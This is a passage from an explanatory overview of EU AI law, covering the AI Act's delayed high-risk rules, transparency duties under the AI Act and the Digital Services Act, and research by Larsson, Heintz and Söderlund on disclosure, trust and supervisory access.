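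The omnibus also changed the Commission's role in setting detailed rules. The Commission must now specify, by August 2027, where other product laws protect people well enough to limit the AI Act's requirements. AI in machinery has largely moved out of the Act. The Commission is to add equivalent requirements to machinery law by delegated act, to apply by August 2028, but it has not yet written them. It no longer approves codes of practice by implementing act, although it still assesses whether they are adequate.

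These events support part of the worry about predictability. The 2024 draft noted that people expected the standards to be in place when the Act began to apply, but they were not. A company that prepared for August 2026 had to guess what a standard would require, and then learned that it had sixteen more months. But the draft focused more on the Commission's discretion and the standards bodies' lack of democratic control than on lateness. Parliament and the Council changed the dates through ordinary legislation. That took less than eight months from the proposal, which also weakens Schrepel's objection that full legislative procedures take years. The same regulation bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

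The standards were still unfinished when Vera Lúcia Raposo published *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* on Verfassungsblog on 1 September 2026. She argues that a delay cannot solve design problems. The standards are meant to serve fields as different as health care, law enforcement and education, and one that works in health care may mean little in the other two. If they are late again, she warns, providers will face the new deadline with the same uncertainty as the old one.

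### Advice to the authorities

In the 2025 chapter, Larsson addresses his advice to the authorities that apply the law, and does not conclude that the EU should simply legislate faster. Developers usually know far more about a new technology than its regulators, so he wants authorities to keep learning about AI in their own fields. Since no single authority can master all of AI, he also wants them to work together, to interpret the law actively, including the laws that already apply, and to tell people how they read it.

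In the case of the rota tool, an equality authority could announce in 2028 that it regards automated rotas as a discrimination risk under existing law, and that companies should keep records of their training data. The tool's maker would then have had a reason to save the documents it later needed. Such guidance does not bind the courts, and authorities in other member states may read the same rule differently. Issuing it also requires authorities with staff and expertise, and the delay in setting them up was one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties.

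## Studies of transparency in AI law and platform law

An authority has to know how a company's systems work before it can advise or check the company. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) both oblige companies to disclose such information to supervisors, and some of it to customers or the public. Larsson wrote about transparency before either law existed. In 2018 he published *Sju nyanser av transparens* ("Seven shades of transparency"), an essay on AI and digital platforms' responsibility for their effects on society. The same year, in an article on consumers in data-driven markets, he made an early version of his case for audits by supervisory authorities. His later work with colleagues also covered competition, since a few platforms control services that very many people use.

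### More than explaining an algorithm

Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, distinguish transparency in AI from algorithmic transparency. To a computer scientist, an algorithm is a finite, step-by-step way of solving a class of problems. Publishing those steps may reveal little about discrimination, because the bias usually comes from the data, not the code, through the mirroring that Larsson described in 2019. Larsson and Heintz therefore want to examine the whole system, including its data, goals and results. Many writers already use "algorithmic transparency" in this broad sense. One report on the subject, for example, lists the algorithm as one of seven things to address.

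Explainable AI concentrates on the model, and Larsson and Heintz name six issues it tends to leave out. Companies may protect code and data as trade secrets. Too much openness can help people game a system, such as one that distributes welfare payments. Users may know too little about data and algorithms to understand an explanation. The metaphors used to explain the mathematics also shape what users understand. Consumer data passes through so many companies that its origin becomes hard to trace. Finally, a personalised service shows each person something different, so an authority with limited access may miss a pattern of discrimination.

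Some of these matters are obstacles to transparency and others are reasons to limit it, so Larsson and Heintz treat transparency as a balance between interests. Privacy can count both for and against transparency. Checking whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, for example, requires knowing which applicants belong to it. Larsson and Heintz identify the competing interests but do not say how much weight each deserves.

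Larsson and Heintz also warn that the word "transparency" sounds good before anyone has said what a company should disclose, because people commonly speak of knowing as seeing. They cite Matthew Crain's study of American data brokers, which found that transparency could deflect regulation and at worst create only "an illusion of reform".

### Who must tell what to whom

The AI Act's main transparency duties have different audiences and different starting dates.

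| Who must disclose | To whom | What | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system (Article 13) | Deployers | Instructions for use, including accuracy, known risks and human oversight | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Provider of a system that interacts with people (Article 50(1)) | Users | That they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
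| Provider of a generative system (Article 50(2)) | Anyone with a tool to detect the mark | A machine-readable mark on the output | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Deployer of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation (Article 50(3)) | People exposed to it | That the system is operating | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployer that publishes deepfakes, or AI text on matters of public interest (Article 50(4)) | The audience | That AI generated or altered the content | 2 August 2026 |
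| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Authorities, on request | Technical documentation | 2 August 2025 |
| The same provider | Firms that build on the model | Its capabilities and limits | 2 August 2025 |
| The same provider | The public | A summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |

A publisher does not have to label AI text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The law firm Reed Smith says nobody has to go back and mark or label content made before 2 August 2026.

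Enforcement of Articles 50 and 53 began that day, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a republished official notice. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) dates the Commission's adoption of its Article 50 guidelines to only thirteen days earlier. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, notes that the postponement of the high-risk rules left Article 50 largely untouched. For now, a job applicant must be told that a recruiter's chatbot is a machine, but the recruiter cannot yet demand the instructions that Article 13 will require for software that ranks applicants. The notice to the applicant does not explain how the chatbot works, so it provides much less than what Larsson and Heintz mean by transparency.

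### Platform law and "high-reach" AI

The DSA has its own transparency duties, the heaviest of which apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. *Regulating high-reach AI* (Söderlund, Engström and colleagues, 2024), which Larsson co-wrote, examines what the law requires of the recommender systems on the largest social media platforms. The term "high-reach AI" refers to systems whose widespread use may create significant risks for people and societies. For example, a recommender that seriously harmed one in 10,000 of a platform's 60 million users would harm 6,000 people, none of whom could see the pattern from their own feed alone.

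The authors sort the duties using a scheme the accounting scholar David Heald published in 2006. Horizontal transparency operates between parties of equal legal standing, here the platform and its users. Vertical transparency operates between the platform and the authorities above it, and between those authorities and the public. The DSA requires platforms to tell users the main parameters of their recommendations (Article 27) and give them reasons for removing content. The largest platforms must also offer users recommendations that do not rely on profiling (Article 38). Their duties towards authorities are to assess systemic risks at least once a year (Article 34), reduce them (Article 35), submit to independent audits (Article 37) and give access to data (Article 40).

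Söderlund and colleagues conclude that the duties towards authorities are the more important change. Users cannot easily judge a complicated and secret system, and they cannot check whether the company's description of it is true. Even if they discovered a harmful practice, they would have little power to stop it. Some harms also appear only when someone adds up the effects on many people.

The research on those harms is mixed. The article cites a review of 23 studies of YouTube's recommender, of which 14 found that it could lead users towards problematic content, seven had mixed results and two found no such effect. The reviewers had limited access to the system, which is a good argument for Article 40, since it also lets approved researchers obtain data. But a platform can ask the authorities to change a request that would expose trade secrets, and must then propose another way to meet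 it. The Commission adopted detailed rules for this access in July 2025, after the article appeared. The authors establish which powers exist in law, but acknowledge that the effect depends on how authorities use them.

### A recommender on a very large platform

Suppose a video-sharing platform with 60 million monthly users in the EU recommends films and clips. The "Wager" article lists recommending films among low-risk tasks, and the AI Act treats it in much the same way. Annex III does not include the recommender, so its provider has no duties under Article 13. Article 50 does not apply either, because the recommender neither talks to people nor generates content. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed treating recommenders on very large social media platforms as high-risk, but the final Act left this out. Only the Act's general rules apply, such as the ban on harmful manipulation.

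Under the DSA, the same platform has to tell users what its suggestions depend on, such as their viewing history and the popularity of each clip. It must also offer an alternative that doesn't use profiling, assess whether the recommender spreads illegal content or damages users' health, and pay for an audit. The AI Act classifies the system mainly by its purpose, while the DSA classifies the service by its reach, so a recommender can be low-risk under the AI Act and heavily regulated under the DSA.

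A subscription service that selects and licenses its own films can fall outside both sets of duties. The DSA's platform rules cover services that store and publish content for their users, and this service publishes only what it chooses. Yet Söderlund and colleagues count film suggestions as high-reach AI and cite a 2017 report that recommendations drive 80% of what people watch on Netflix. The gap may matter less than that figure suggests, since a licensed catalogue is unlikely to contain much illegal content or disinformation, but it matters more if the concern is how a company steers people's time and attention. A video-sharing platform with 30 million users falls in between, since it must state its main parameters but does not have to assess systemic risks.

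If the large platform adds a chatbot that discusses films and makes images, Article 50 requires the chatbot's provider to make sure that users know it is AI and that its images carry a machine-readable mark. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model, who may be the platform's owner or a supplier, has the duties in Article 53. The platform must also include the chatbot in its DSA risk assessment, before launch if the chatbot is likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

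The Commission is applying this last duty to X, the social network formerly called Twitter. On 26 January 2026, it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding the chatbot Grok, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Bellissens (2026) writes in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that people had used Grok extensively to make nude images of women and children. The Commission also extended an older investigation of X's recommender to cover X's planned switch to a system based on Grok, according to IT-Online. Opening an investigation does not establish a breach. The planned switch does show how the Digital Services Act and the AI Act can both be relevant to a recommender, because the developer of a general-purpose model has duties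 under the AI Act even if the recommender built on it is not high-risk.

Both laws use the term "systemic risk", but *AI Act and DSA* points out that the AI Act ties it exclusively to general-purpose models. In the DSA it concerns the effects of a whole service, whatever technology causes them. To limit duplication, the AI Act's preamble presumes that when a model is part of a very large platform, the DSA's risk management satisfies the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

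### Does disclosure create trust?

Larsson and Heintz describe a hypothesis from research on explainable AI that people leave many AI applications unused partly because they do not trust them, and that explaining a system should therefore help people understand and trust it. Their article is conceptual and does not test this hypothesis.

Experiments on a simpler kind of disclosure found the opposite effect. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report thirteen experiments in which people trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who did not. The effect appeared for professors, analysts and investment funds, among others, and persisted when disclosure was compulsory. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI. The experiments tested trust in people and organisations that use AI in their work, so they do not show how customers react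 to a notice on a chatbot, but they are evidence against the idea that disclosure in itself creates trust. This is a problem for a law meant to promote the uptake of AI, but less of one if the law aims for people to trust a system only as much as it deserves.

Fuller explanations of automated decisions are harder to obtain. Söderlund's doctoral thesis, *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI* (2025), includes a study of the right to "meaningful information" about such decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Volunteers in five countries asked 26 insurers how they had set the price of their home insurance. The researchers could conclude only that the right was open to different interpretations, and they disagreed among themselves about its meaning. Customers who receive an insurer's answer may not know whether it is complete, so it gives them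 little basis for trust.

The Lund researchers raised these doubts at a symposium on transparency in the AI Act on 1 October 2025. Larsson gave the opening overview, and Söderlund spoke about when an AI system counts as transparent. The programme in AI Lund's *European AI Act* also lists talks titled "Transparent but incomprehensible" and "Why transparency, and is it enough?"

### Disclosure to supervisors

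Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, which she wrote alone, argues for transparency towards a different audience. She adopts the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's idea of "qualified transparency", in which expert bodies see everything they need but must keep it confidential. This would let an authority check a company's data for bias without showing the data to competitors.

Söderlund finds that the AI Act largely adopts this idea. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can fully access the documentation of high-risk systems and the data used to train and test them. They can also demand the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can see the documentation too. Notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some products before sale, cannot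 see the source code, although the Commission's 2021 proposal would have let them.

Companies can assess most Annex III systems themselves, so a system may go on sale before any outsider examines it. Söderlund argues that some of these systems may be as risky as medical software, which requires an outside assessment. Even with access to a system, an outsider may not understand how it works, since some models are hard even for their developers to explain. Until the high-risk duties begin, companies also do not have to produce much of the documentation that the authorities are entitled to see.

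The authorities also need enough staff to use their powers. Söderlund and Larsson (2024), in *Enforcement Design Patterns in EU Law*, compare the AI Act with the GDPR, which relies mainly on national authorities. According to the summary in Söderlund's thesis, the AI Act follows a similar pattern apart from the AI Office's role, and this could lead to uneven enforcement. Under the GDPR, 21 data protection authorities said they lacked the people, technology and money to do their work effectively. Söderlund and Larsson therefore want the member states to cooperate closely at EU level. AI authorities could plausibly have the same problems, but the comparison cannot show that they will.

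The large video platform is less exposed to that danger because the Commission supervises its compliance with the DSA's heaviest duties. The Commission's AI Office also enforces the AI Act for systems built into very large platforms. Usually, only national authorities will supervise the software that ranks job applicants.

Confidential supervision can also leave the public unable to judge the supervisor. Söderlund describes a US Federal Trade Commission investigation into whether Google had manipulated search results to favour its own services. The agency closed the case with a short statement, and Pasquale suspects that its politically appointed commissioners had overruled a recommendation to sue. In the EU, similar allegations led to a fine of €2.42 billion in 2017. The DSA offers some protection against cases being closed with so little explanation, because the European Commission must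 publish its decisions on breaches and fines. However, a decision not to open an investigation may go unpublished.
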